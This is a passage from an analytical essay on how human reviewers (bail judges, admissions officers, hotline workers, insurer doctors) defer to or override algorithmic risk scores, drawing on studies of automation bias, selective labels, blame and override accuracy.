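| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.23) |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 (−0.34 to 1.46) |
| All disagreements | 14,305 | 4.38% | 3.96% | +0.42 (−0.23 to 1.07) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw. The effect is small in absolute terms, but few of these applicants were admitted, so an increase of 1.07 percentage points from a base of 3.96 percent would raise an applicant's chances by about 27 percent. The experiment rules out that officers mechanically follow the score, but the effect could still be large enough to matter to an applicant.

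In the study by Lee and colleagues, admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, whichever model had produced it. The researchers take this as evidence that the scores influenced decisions, but we would expect the same rise if admissions officers had ignored the scores, since the models had learned to predict the university's own admission decisions.

If officers followed the scores, larger disagreements between the models should have had larger effects. Lee and colleagues find no consistent pattern like this, though half of their breakdown appears to have its signs reversed. For instance, where Model 1's score was three deciles higher, officers admitted 5.3 percent of applicants after seeing the higher score and 1.6 percent after seeing the lower, but the table prints this gain of 3.7 points as a loss. Correcting the signs still shows no steady trend. The effect is about +2.4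 points for gaps of three deciles and −4.3 for gaps of five, where there were only 462 applicants. The correction matters more for applicants whom at least one model placed in the top two deciles. Their average effect changes from a loss to a gain of about half a point, plus or minus roughly two points, and the two statistically significant results in that group are both gains rather than one gain and one loss.

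The design has an advantage over hiding the score, because officers saw a score with every file and had no reason to treat it as an occasional extra. But since every file had a score, we can't use the design to learn what would have happened without one. For example, officers could use scores to choose which files to read first, and both models may have affected that order in similar ways. A small effect could mean that officers paid the score little attention, or that they relied on it but treated a difference of a decile or two as unimportant.

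The result may not apply to other institutions. It comes from one university in one year, with experienced officers and a coarse score that the university presented as a rough guide. The university didn't use a cut-off to admit or reject applicants, and officers could disagree with the score without a supervisor's approval. Most of the disagreements concerned applicants in the middle deciles, who had little chance of admission whatever the screen showed.

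### Outcomes that nobody can observe

To tell whether a score improved a decision rather than just changed it, we need to know how cases turned out, and often the decision itself prevents us from finding out. Suppose a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants and jails the rest, and 60 of those she releases miss their court date. We want to know whether a tool would have chosen better. If the tool would have released someone she jailed, we can't observe whether he would have appeared in court. We see outcomes only for people who received one of the two decisions, a problem called *selective labels*. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, data on released defendants show how likely someone is to fail given that a judge already thought him safe enough to release, not how likely defendants in general are to fail.

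An evaluator might assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi object that this ignores private information. Two men might have identical records, but one has told his sister that he plans to leave the state. The judge hears this and jails him. If the evaluator predicts his behavior from the other man's, her decision looks needlessly harsh. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in these missing outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may also set bail that the defendant then has to pay. Some people therefore stay in jail because they are poor, whatever the judge thought of their risk.

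When courts assign cases to judges at random, we can estimate how often some of the defendants a strict judge jails would have missed court if released. Suppose a second, more lenient judge also receives 1,000 defendants, releases 900 of them, and sees 135 miss court. Because the cases were assigned at random, the two judges' defendants should be alike. The lenient judge released 300 more people than the strict judge, and 75 more missed court. If she would release everyone the strict judge would, then about 25 percent of the defendants whom only she would release miss court, compared with 10 percent of those the strict judge releases.

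We can then test an algorithm on the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes we know. The algorithm picks the 300 with the highest scores, and we treat them as if she had jailed them. If 45 of the remaining 600 missed court, the algorithm would have released as many people as the strict judge, and 15 fewer of them would have missed court. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this method, called *contraction*, as a heuristic. It makes the algorithm look somewhat better than it is, because the lenient judge has already jailed 100 people, perhaps for reasons not in the records. The comparison is also unfair if the judge was trying to prevent something other than missed court dates.

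Random assignment cannot show how many of those 100 people would have missed court. If none would have, the failure rate with everyone released would be 13.5 percent, and if all would have, 23.5 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Kleinberg and colleagues, in a 2018 study of bail, used random assignment to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, and tried several assumptions about private information for those whom even the most lenient judges jailed. A later study of judges' overrides also relies on random assignment.

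Researchers can sometimes choose an outcome that is recorded for everyone. The Colorado trial used hospital records, which cover children whether or not an investigator visited them. If Grimon and Mills had relied on injuries that investigators found, they would have had no information about the roughly 70 percent of reports that the teams screened out.

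## Why reviewers follow a score

A trial can show that a score changed decisions without showing why reviewers followed it. A reviewer may not have looked closely enough to notice an error. The score may have changed her own estimate, or made her care more about the danger it measures. She may have disagreed but thought it safer to keep quiet, or she may have had 200 more files to get through that day. These causes often act together, but they need different responses, because training that helps a reviewer pay closer attention will do little for one who is afraid to disagree.

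### Attention

*Automation bias* is the tendency to miss errors when an automated aid does not flag them, and to accept errors when the aid proposes them. Psychologists first studied it in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it made errors of *omission*, missing events it failed to report, and errors of *commission*, following its recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

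A radiologist makes an error of omission when she misses a tumour that the software did not mark, and an error of commission when she orders a biopsy of harmless tissue because the software marked it. An error of omission usually means she looked less carefully. An error of commission can also happen when she looks carefully and sees nothing wrong, but decides the software must be right.

Experienced professionals sometimes follow wrong suggestions too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade supposedly from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the last 40. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced chose correctly 82 percent of the time when it was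 right and 46 percent when it was wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, then showed them a system's advice. The advice improved the experts' performance overall, but the researchers measured a 7 percent rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned a correct evaluation. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it appeared to make them more serious.

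Hospitals are unlikely to buy software that is wrong as often as the suggestions in the mammography experiment, but a more accurate tool is harder to supervise. Suppose a reviewer has 2,000 cases a year and needs five minutes to check the tool's work on each, or about 167 hours in total. If the tool is wrong in 20 percent of cases, she finds an error every 25 minutes, but at 1 percent she finds one only about every eight hours. During those hours the tool's answers are all correct, and her supervisor notices only that she is working slowly.

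A tool's rare errors are also hard for a reviewer to tell apart from her own. If the tool is wrong in 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and the reviewer, working alone, would be wrong in 100, with no connection between their mistakes, they would disagree in 108 cases. She would be wrong in 99 of those and the tool in 9. By always deferring to the tool, she would avoid 99 mistakes and make 9 others. A sensible person could therefore learn from experience to distrust her own doubts, and it would be odd to call that deference a bias.

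The reviewer can help the nine people whose cases the tool got wrong only if she can tell which of her doubts are well founded. A doubt based on a fact missing from the tool's data, like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example, deserves more trust than a general unease about the file.

Habit may make it harder for reviewers to notice when a score is wrong. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on systems that provide direct answers rather than help people deliberate. People relied on these systems more over time, and when the guidance later turned out to be wrong, they missed even obvious errors. The article is a commentary and gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how quickly or how much vigilance declines.

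### Anchoring and changed weights

Even a reviewer who pays full attention can end up closer to the score than if she had not seen it. *Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number that a person has already seen. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite several experiments in which judges showed anchoring when deciding hypothetical cases.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used real court cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. The mistakes affected the sentences that judges imposed, even though an arithmetic error contains no information about the offender. The judges may have anchored on the recommended sentence, or they may have trusted the calculation and meant to comply with the guidelines.

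In laboratory experiments, seeing a score often has only a modest effect on people's predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice.

A score can also change a decision without changing the reviewer's prediction. For example, a judge might think that a defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing court, but plan to release him because he would lose his job in jail. The tool then reports the same 30 percent. Because the screen shows the risk but not the job, she gives the risk more weight than before and detains him.

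Earlier experiments could not separate this from an ordinary change of prediction. In one of them, 340 judges sentenced imaginary defendants. With a risk assessment they were more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. They may have revised their estimates of each man's risk, or they may have begun to care more about risk. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, set out to distinguish the two. They treated a decision as having two stages. A person forms a perceived risk, r, and then weighs it against other aims. The second stage is a function

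P(detain | r)

which gives the probability of detention at each level of perceived risk. If a tool only improves predictions, it changes r and leaves the function alone. If people become more likely to detain at the same r, the tool has changed how they weigh risk.

Green and Chen recruited 2,140 Americans online and had them decide on either pretrial release or government loans for home improvement. Seeing a risk assessment made participants' predictions more accurate in both settings, but it also changed how they factored perceived risk into their decisions. In the pretrial setting, they reacted more sharply to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. In the loans setting, they became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which cut the aid they granted by 8.3 percent. These shifts counteracted the potential benefit of better predictions.

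The participants were not judges or loan officers. Green and Chen reply that professionals share many of the same weaknesses, and that studies have found financial professionals even more prone than laypeople to loss aversion and to the effects of being reminded of risk. Those findings are a good reason to run the experiment on loan officers, but we can't assume the result. The change in weights also wasn't necessarily for the worse, since the participants may have cared too little about defaults to begin with. But the experiment shows how an agency could buy a tool to improve its forecasts and end up with a tighter lending policy that no one had proposed or defended.

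### Blame

Kentucky's bail reform of June 2011 lets researchers study a recommendation separately from the prediction behind it. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the reform. The legislature kept the scoring the same but recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls *lenient bail*, for low- and moderate-risk defendants. About 90 percent of cases scored below 14, the cut-off for this recommendation, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 percent. A cut-off that matched their existing practice would have been about 4.

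Albright's explanation starts from the costs to the judge herself. Let p be the probability that a defendant released on lenient bail commits misconduct, and c what that would cost her in reputation. Let q be the probability that money bail keeps him in jail, and k what detaining him costs her. She grants lenient bail when

p × c < q × k.

If p = 0.2, c = 10, q = 0.5 and k = 3, with c and k in arbitrary units of embarrassment, the judge's expected embarrassment is pc = 2 from leniency and qk = 1.5 from money bail, so she sets money bail. Now the legislature recommends leniency. If something goes wrong, she can say that she followed the recommendation, so c falls to 7. Her expected embarrassment from leniency is now 1.4, and she chooses it, although her view of the defendant has not changed. If recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk, the reform should have had no effect,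 because judges already had the information.

The reform raised the rate of lenient bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent, an increase of about 50 percent, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. But it also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase may come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time.

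Albright compared how much the use of lenient bail changed at each cut-off before and after the reform. The label "high" and the extra felony convictions among defendants with 14 points both predated the reform, so subtracting the earlier gap removes their effect. The cut-off between low and moderate risk serves as a check, since the recommendation is the same on both sides of it.

| Cut-off | Gap in lenient bail before reform | Gap after reform | Change |
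|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (recommendation ends) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (recommendation unchanged) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

At the lower cut-off, the gap before the reform was 80 percent of the gap after it. Albright infers that judges consulted the risk level in about 80 percent of cases before they had to. Their new use of it in the other 20 percent could account for part of the 6.2-point increase in lenient bail. The label "high" changed the rate of lenient bail by at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8), so those cases could account for at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The recommendation itself therefore raised lenient bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail, so this is an increase of 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases. McKay, citing an earlier version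 of the study, gives an increase of 50 percent for defendants just below the cut-off.

The range reflects uncertainty about how often judges used the risk level, but not sampling error, and it assumes that judges consulted the level equally often near both cut-offs. The data from before the reform also cover less than three months. Albright has a simpler test that avoids some of these difficulties. When a person arrested for a misdemeanour has a score of zero, the label "low risk" gives the judge no information that she can't see for herself. The share of these defendants given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

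Information is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the effect. Blame is a plausible one, but other explanations remain. The recommendation came from the legislature, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should defer to lawmakers. Judges who departed from it also had to give a reason, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright's direct evidence about blame consists of anecdotes, such as the Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. The district attorney's critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. An undated abstract of Albright's study makes a weaker claim, attributing the results only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

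Judges did not extend the benefit equally. According to Albright's March 2024 draft, the reform raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The two groups had received it at similar rates before the reform. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail even if judges had always followed the recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

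Most of this difference came from differences between judges rather than from how each judge treated defendants of different races. When Albright let the reform's effect vary by judge, the racial difference in that effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants changed their practice less. Fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black in over half of Kentucky's counties, but more than 30 percent are in a handful of others, so uneven responses across counties produce a racial gap statewide. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in more racially mixed counties, but did not test this. The 2025 version of the paper omits the racial analysis.

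Elections are another way to study blame, because they change how closely the public watches a judge without changing what she knows about a defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following more of these recommendations did not noticeably protect the public.

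The timing is hard to explain by inattention or new trust in the algorithm, since neither should fade after the election. However, a judge who wanted to look tough would detain more high-risk defendants before an election even if she had never seen a recommendation. We would want to know whether she also became harsher towards people the algorithm recommended for release, which would mean she was responding to voters more than to the algorithm.

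Together, the Kentucky results and the elections study suggest that fear of blame can push judges toward leniency or away from it, because a recommendation to release makes leniency safer for the judge and a recommendation to detain makes it riskier. An institution may therefore be able to make its staff bolder or more cautious by changing the recommendation, whether or not the prediction improves.

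### Time and volume

Some reviewers have so little time that they can do nothing except agree. The best-known example is PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna described in *How Cigna Saves by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023). The software checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna would cover the treatment. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and took an average of 1.2 seconds over each.

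Cigna disputed the account. It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures by matching codes, and that it does not deny anyone care, since the review happens after treatment. This affects how we judge the harm, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

The figure of 1.2 seconds is an average, the time spent on a batch divided by the number of claims in it. For 300,000 claims it comes to 100 hours of doctors' time. Some claims may have received a minute and others none. However those hours were divided, the doctors could not have read most of the patients' records, so unless someone else had read them beforehand, the doctors could not have been exercising medical judgment on each claim. We can't tell from the timing how many of the denials were wrong, or whether a doctor with ten minutes for each claim would have reversed many of them. She might have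 reversed few if the list was sound and the codes were accurate.

From 2014, Poland's employment offices used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) examined the system for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Clerks could change a profile, but official data showed that they changed fewer than 1 in 100. The labour ministry said that profiling supported clerks, who kept the final say.

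As with any adherence rate, we can't infer from such a low rate of changes what the clerks would have decided alone, though it suggests their power was rather theoretical. Clerks also took part in the interview that produced the profile, so a clerk who wanted a different result could have recorded a doubtful answer differently and had nothing to change afterwards. The Polish figure is weaker evidence of haste than the Cigna figure because it counts outcomes and doesn't measure how long anyone spent on them.

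Time pressure also strengthens the other causes. A hurried reviewer checks less and so finds fewer errors, which gives her less reason to check. If her office measures how many cases she closes, disagreeing with the score slows her down in a way her manager can see, while an error she lets through may never be discovered. Spatola argues that productivity targets and pressure to standardise make relying on the system both socially and cognitively rational, which would make working conditions more to blame than the reviewer's own thinking.

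### Why judges seem to defer less

In courts, by contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review finds no evidence that judges rely too much on risk assessments or use them as a mental shortcut. Judges often depart from the recommendations. The first field trial to randomise whether judges received a risk assessment covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received one followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time, and their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without one. The review also cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which recommendations lost influence over time, the opposite of what we would expect if judges were developing automation bias.

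Frequent departures from the recommendations don't prove that judges consider each one, since a judge could reject 30 percent and accept the rest without reading them. The error rates are better evidence, because a judge who accepted all the tool's mistakes would make more errors, unless the tool prevented about as many as it caused. However, the review is not systematic, and it is based on a few tools in mostly American courts.

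The Kentucky reform shows that a recommendation can influence judges a good deal and still fail to persuade them in most cases. Among defendants whom the legislature wanted released without money bail, the share who were granted such release rose from 31 to 46 percent, so judges were still setting money bail or ordering detention for more than half. The effect on who actually left jail was smaller, partly because many defendants had already been paying their bail and going home. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that pretrial release of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent, when following every recommendation would have raised it by 37 points. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges were "going back to their prior ways", and more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

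Speed alone cannot explain why these judges kept so much independence, because they too decided within minutes, over the telephone. But they heard about one person at a time, including the alleged offence, and could reject a recommendation in a couple of words, without penalty. Following many of the recommendations also meant taking a risk they had not chosen, and the legislature protected them only partly, since voters could still punish them. A doctor who approves a batch of denials is in nearly the opposite position. Agreeing is quickest, the patient bears most of the harm from a mistake, and the doctor may never hear of it.

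Professional identity probably matters as well. Green and Chen cite ethnographic research in which judges resisted risk assessments because they disliked the idea that the tools might replace or monitor them. A judge is used to making the decision, while a clerk who enters answers into a form may not be.

Some of the contrast may come from differences in the evidence rather than in how people behave. Researchers have compared judges' decisions with and without a risk assessment, while the Cigna and Polish figures have no comparison group. If Cigna had hidden the software's verdict on a random sample of claims and given its doctors enough time to read the records, we could estimate how many of the 300,000 denials they would have made on their own.

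## When reviewers override, and whether they are right

A judge who rejects 30 percent of a tool's recommendations is not rubber-stamping them, but she could be correcting its mistakes or adding her own. It helps to know why she overrides. Suppose a tool recommends detaining a man because he has missed three court dates, and the judge releases him. She may have private information, such as that he was in hospital on all three dates. She may agree that he could miss court again but release him so that he can look after his disabled mother, an aim the tool ignores. The override may come from noise, such as her good mood, or from prejudice, if she assumes he is reliable because he is white and well dressed. Or she may override out of resistance, because she resents the tool or the managers who count how often she follows it.

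### What each reason leaves in the data

If a judge has useful private information, the defendants she releases against the algorithm's recommendation will return to court more often than their scores predict. We can also fit a statistical model to her past decisions, using only the recorded facts, and let the model decide in her place. If she does better than the model, she is probably drawing on useful information that is missing from the records.

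Judges who override the tool to pursue an aim it doesn't account for may worsen the outcome it predicts, because they accept some risk to achieve that aim. But their overrides should follow a regular pattern, such as leniency towards carers in every month of the year.

When a judge's decisions are noisy, she treats similar defendants differently from one day to the next, and a model of her decisions does better than she does because it averages out the effects of her moods. Prejudice is more regular and produces a pattern by race or neighbourhood without improving outcomes. An unwritten aim can produce the same kind of pattern. Court records may show that a judge is lenient with young people, but they don't establish whether she should be.

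Reviewers who resist a tool do so largely regardless of the particular case. A reviewer who ignores the tool decides as she did before it was introduced, and her decisions do not change abruptly at its cut-off. To avoid open disagreement, she may instead change the answers she enters into the tool, which would leave suspiciously many cases just below the cut-off and hardly any overrides.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

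A fair test of overrides should not count leniency as a mistake. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) devised such a test for 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16 percent of cases. Judges released 54 percent of those defendants and detained 12 percent of those it recommended for release. They made about nine lenient overrides and ten harsh ones per 100 cases.

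The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of *pretrial misconduct*, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Let M_j be the share of the defendants released by judge j who commit misconduct. Let M_s(j) be the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is

ΔM_j = M_j − M_s(j)

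If she releases more people than the tool recommends but ranks them in the same order, ΔM_j is zero. It is positive if her ranking is worse than the algorithm's and negative if it is better.

Because of selective labels, we can't observe M_s(j) directly: the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed. But defendants in this city were assigned to judges more or less by chance, once we allow for the time of the shift, so we can use other judges' decisions to estimate it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 17 percent of those released commit misconduct. We look at all defendants in the city whose scores are among the lowest 80 percent. Judges who release 80 percent of this group see 13 percent misconduct among those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see 13.5 percent. Extending this linear trend to a judge who releases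 the whole group gives 14 percent, our estimate of M_s(j). The judge's discretion has added 3 percentage points, or 24 cases of misconduct among her 800 releases.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. They estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

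This last result is less damning than it sounds, because the algorithm itself did only slightly better than chance. The estimated misconduct rate is 14.7 percent if judges release everyone, and 13.8 percent if they release only those the tool recommends. A judge who did slightly worse than the algorithm could therefore do worse than chance. The 69 percent figure is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 41 to 97 percent.

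The result also depends heavily on the extended line. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct. If the rate for all defendants is 14.7 percent, only about 9 percent of those jailed would have committed misconduct if released, and judges would have been jailing the safer defendants. If the overall rate were two standard errors higher, the figure for those jailed would be about 20 percent, and judges on average would have done better than chance.

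The comparison with the algorithm is firmer because at least one judge released nearly everyone with a low score, which leaves less to guess. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst behaviour from the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

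Money bail may explain part of the judges' poor results. The researchers count a defendant as released if he pays his bail and as detained if he cannot, so a judge's results partly depend on who has money. A judge who sets the same bail for two men may jail the safer one because he is poorer. This is still a harmful result of her decision, but it is different from misjudging the risk each man poses.

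### What the better judges used

Because individual judges' results are noisy, Angelova and colleagues called a judge "low-skill" only if there was at least a 90 percent probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise. The high-skill group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse, but on average its members reduced misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the low-skill judges raised it by 3.5. The difference was not just luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

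High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. Models of each group's decisions based on those facts alone performed almost identically. High-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, which suggests they had useful private information. Low-skill judges did worse than theirs, which suggests noise in their decisions.

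Low-skill judges were harsher than high-skill judges towards defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although both factors predicted misconduct only weakly. They were more lenient towards people charged with violence against adults, a charge that did predict misconduct. They set money bail more often, while high-skill judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey, low-skill judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

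The clearest evidence of noise is that one defendant's case affected some judges' decisions about others. Judges sometimes heard the case of a defendant arrested for serious violence while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over their next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed.

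Good judges would not be easy to pick out in advance, because experience, gender, race, party and a law degree did not predict skill. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but that would be a crude way to decide whose overrides to allow. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so efforts to reduce disparities do not explain why the others did worse.

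Elsewhere too, harsh overrides seem to have done little to improve safety, according to Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* Judges who usually followed recommendations to release let out more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. The judges who departed from the tool often gave more weight than it did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. If they had known something useful about the people they detained, we would expect their defendants to reoffend less, unless time in jail made some of them more likely to offend later.

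Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who overrode recommendations often made worse hires overall.

### Young defendants in Virginia

A judge passing sentence may have several lawful aims, whereas a bail judge in that city had only one. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. Young people reoffend more often, so a tool that predicts reoffending will give them high scores, but many people think they are less to blame for their crimes and have more to lose from prison.

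Imagine 100 young offenders, of whom 30 will reoffend if they stay out of prison, and 100 older ones, of whom 20 will. A community programme has room for 100 people. A tool would choose the older group, and 20 of them would reoffend. A judge who chooses the younger group will see 30 reoffend. If she is trying only to prevent crime, her choice is a mistake. But if she also thinks that prison is a worse punishment for a 19-year-old, she may accept ten more people reoffending to keep the younger group out of prison.

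We therefore cannot evaluate these judges the way we evaluate the bail judges. Angelova and colleagues likewise say that when sentencing law permits several aims and the tool predicts only one, a worse result on that aim does not show that discretion made the decision worse. Outside critics can still ask whether judges would defend their leniency as a policy, and whether they show it equally to all young defendants.

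It is also unclear why the scores lost influence over time in Stevenson and Doleac's study. Judges may have come to resent the tool, learned that it gave them little useful information, or stopped looking at it once it was no longer new. A falling adherence rate would fit all three explanations. Interviews might help to distinguish them, and so might comparing courts where managers kept promoting the tool with courts where managers lost interest.

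### When Allegheny's tool displayed the wrong score

A computer fault in Allegheny County let researchers study overrides of scores that were wrong. After the screening tool launched in August 2016, some database queries returned zeros in error, so parts of a family's history did not reach the model. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, in 10,946 reports up to December 2017.

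The workers did use the tool. For reports whose correct score was high enough for a mandatory screen-in, the investigation rate rose from 65 percent before the launch to 77 percent after it. For other reports it fell from 61 to 49 percent.

But workers did not follow wrong scores blindly. Among reports with similar allegations and the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the screen showed too low a score as when it showed the correct one. Simply following the screen would have made those investigations less likely. Investigators were also more likely to offer services to families whose scores were too low, or to reopen an old case, so the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile.

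The figure of 1.7 also points to a weakness in the evidence. An artificially low score is not a reason to investigate a family more often, so the fault did not affect families at random, and those it affected must have differed from the others in ways that the correct score did not capture. We can conclude that the workers used other information, but not how often they would catch the same error in an ordinary case. They also had advantages that many reviewers lack. Their records system still contained the correct history, and many of them had learned to read it before the tool existed.

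Workers may have found errors in the other direction harder to override. In 41 reports, the fault wrongly produced the mandatory flag, so a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. Workers investigated these reports more often than similar ones without the flag, and the investigations less often led to services. Automation bias could explain this, as could reluctance to seek a supervisor's approval, but 41 reports are too few to establish either.

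Judges in Maryland showed nearly the reverse pattern in Bushway, Owens and Piehl's study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, they tended to follow recommended sentences that were mistakenly too short but to discount those that were mistakenly too long. Perhaps people check most carefully for the error they would most regret, which for a hotline worker is leaving a child in danger.

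### The racial gap in Allegheny County

The popular claim that workers cut the same tool's racial gap from 20 percentage points to 9 is based on a 2022 paper by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) revised the figures to 17.9 and 7.1 after the county supplied corrected data.

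| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, simulated | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The larger gap would have occurred if the county had investigated every child with a high score. The actual gap barely changed when the county introduced the tool. The workers did not become more even-handed than before, but they avoided the wider gap that following the tool would have produced.

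The simulated tool also screens in 58 percent of all children, many more than the workers did, which may partly explain why its gap is larger. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* removes this difference by holding the number of investigations fixed. It counts reports rather than children, and compares reports involving at least one Black child with all others. Measured this way, the gap is 15 points for the tool alone and 9 for workers using it, so the workers' advantage shrinks to 6 points. The workers' gap was also 9 points before they had the tool.

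A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better judgment. A county that chose families by lottery would have no racial gap, and anyone who follows an unequal score loosely will tend to reproduce less of its inequality. The workers were not neutral either. At the same score and for similar allegations, a report involving a Black child had about 1.5 times the odds of an investigation, both before and after the launch. Workers responded to differences in the score similarly regardless of the child's race, and the racial gap in their decisions was smaller than the tool's because they also relied on factors besides the score.

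To judge whether the workers had good reasons to override the tool, we would want to know who was more accurate. The first analysis found that the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it. With the corrected data, the workers were 2 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because the workers were not trying to predict the outcomes the tool was trained to predict.

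### Why hotlines may differ from courts

Differences in what they could see may explain much of why hotline workers caught errors while bail judges mostly made things worse. A hotline worker reads the allegation, which the score leaves out. The bail judges usually decided from a short written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked him nothing. Such a judge has little information that the algorithm lacks and plenty of irrelevant detail to react to.

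Members of Colorado's teams can also argue with each other. Grimon and Mills think that discussion may have been important to their trial's results, and they found that the tool reduced disparities more in larger teams. A colleague can ask why a missing telephone number matters, whereas a bail judge decides alone. But in Allegheny a single call worker makes the first decision, so discussion cannot be the whole explanation.

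Some of the contrast comes from how researchers measured success. They evaluated the bail judges on the one outcome that the judges were legally required to prevent. They evaluated the Allegheny workers partly on whether colleagues later offered the family services. That is another human decision, and its result is unknown for families that nobody investigated. Angelova and colleagues also looked for differences in skill between judges, whereas the Allegheny results are averages. Some hotline workers' overrides may be no better than those of the low-skill judges.

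### Citing the score when it helps

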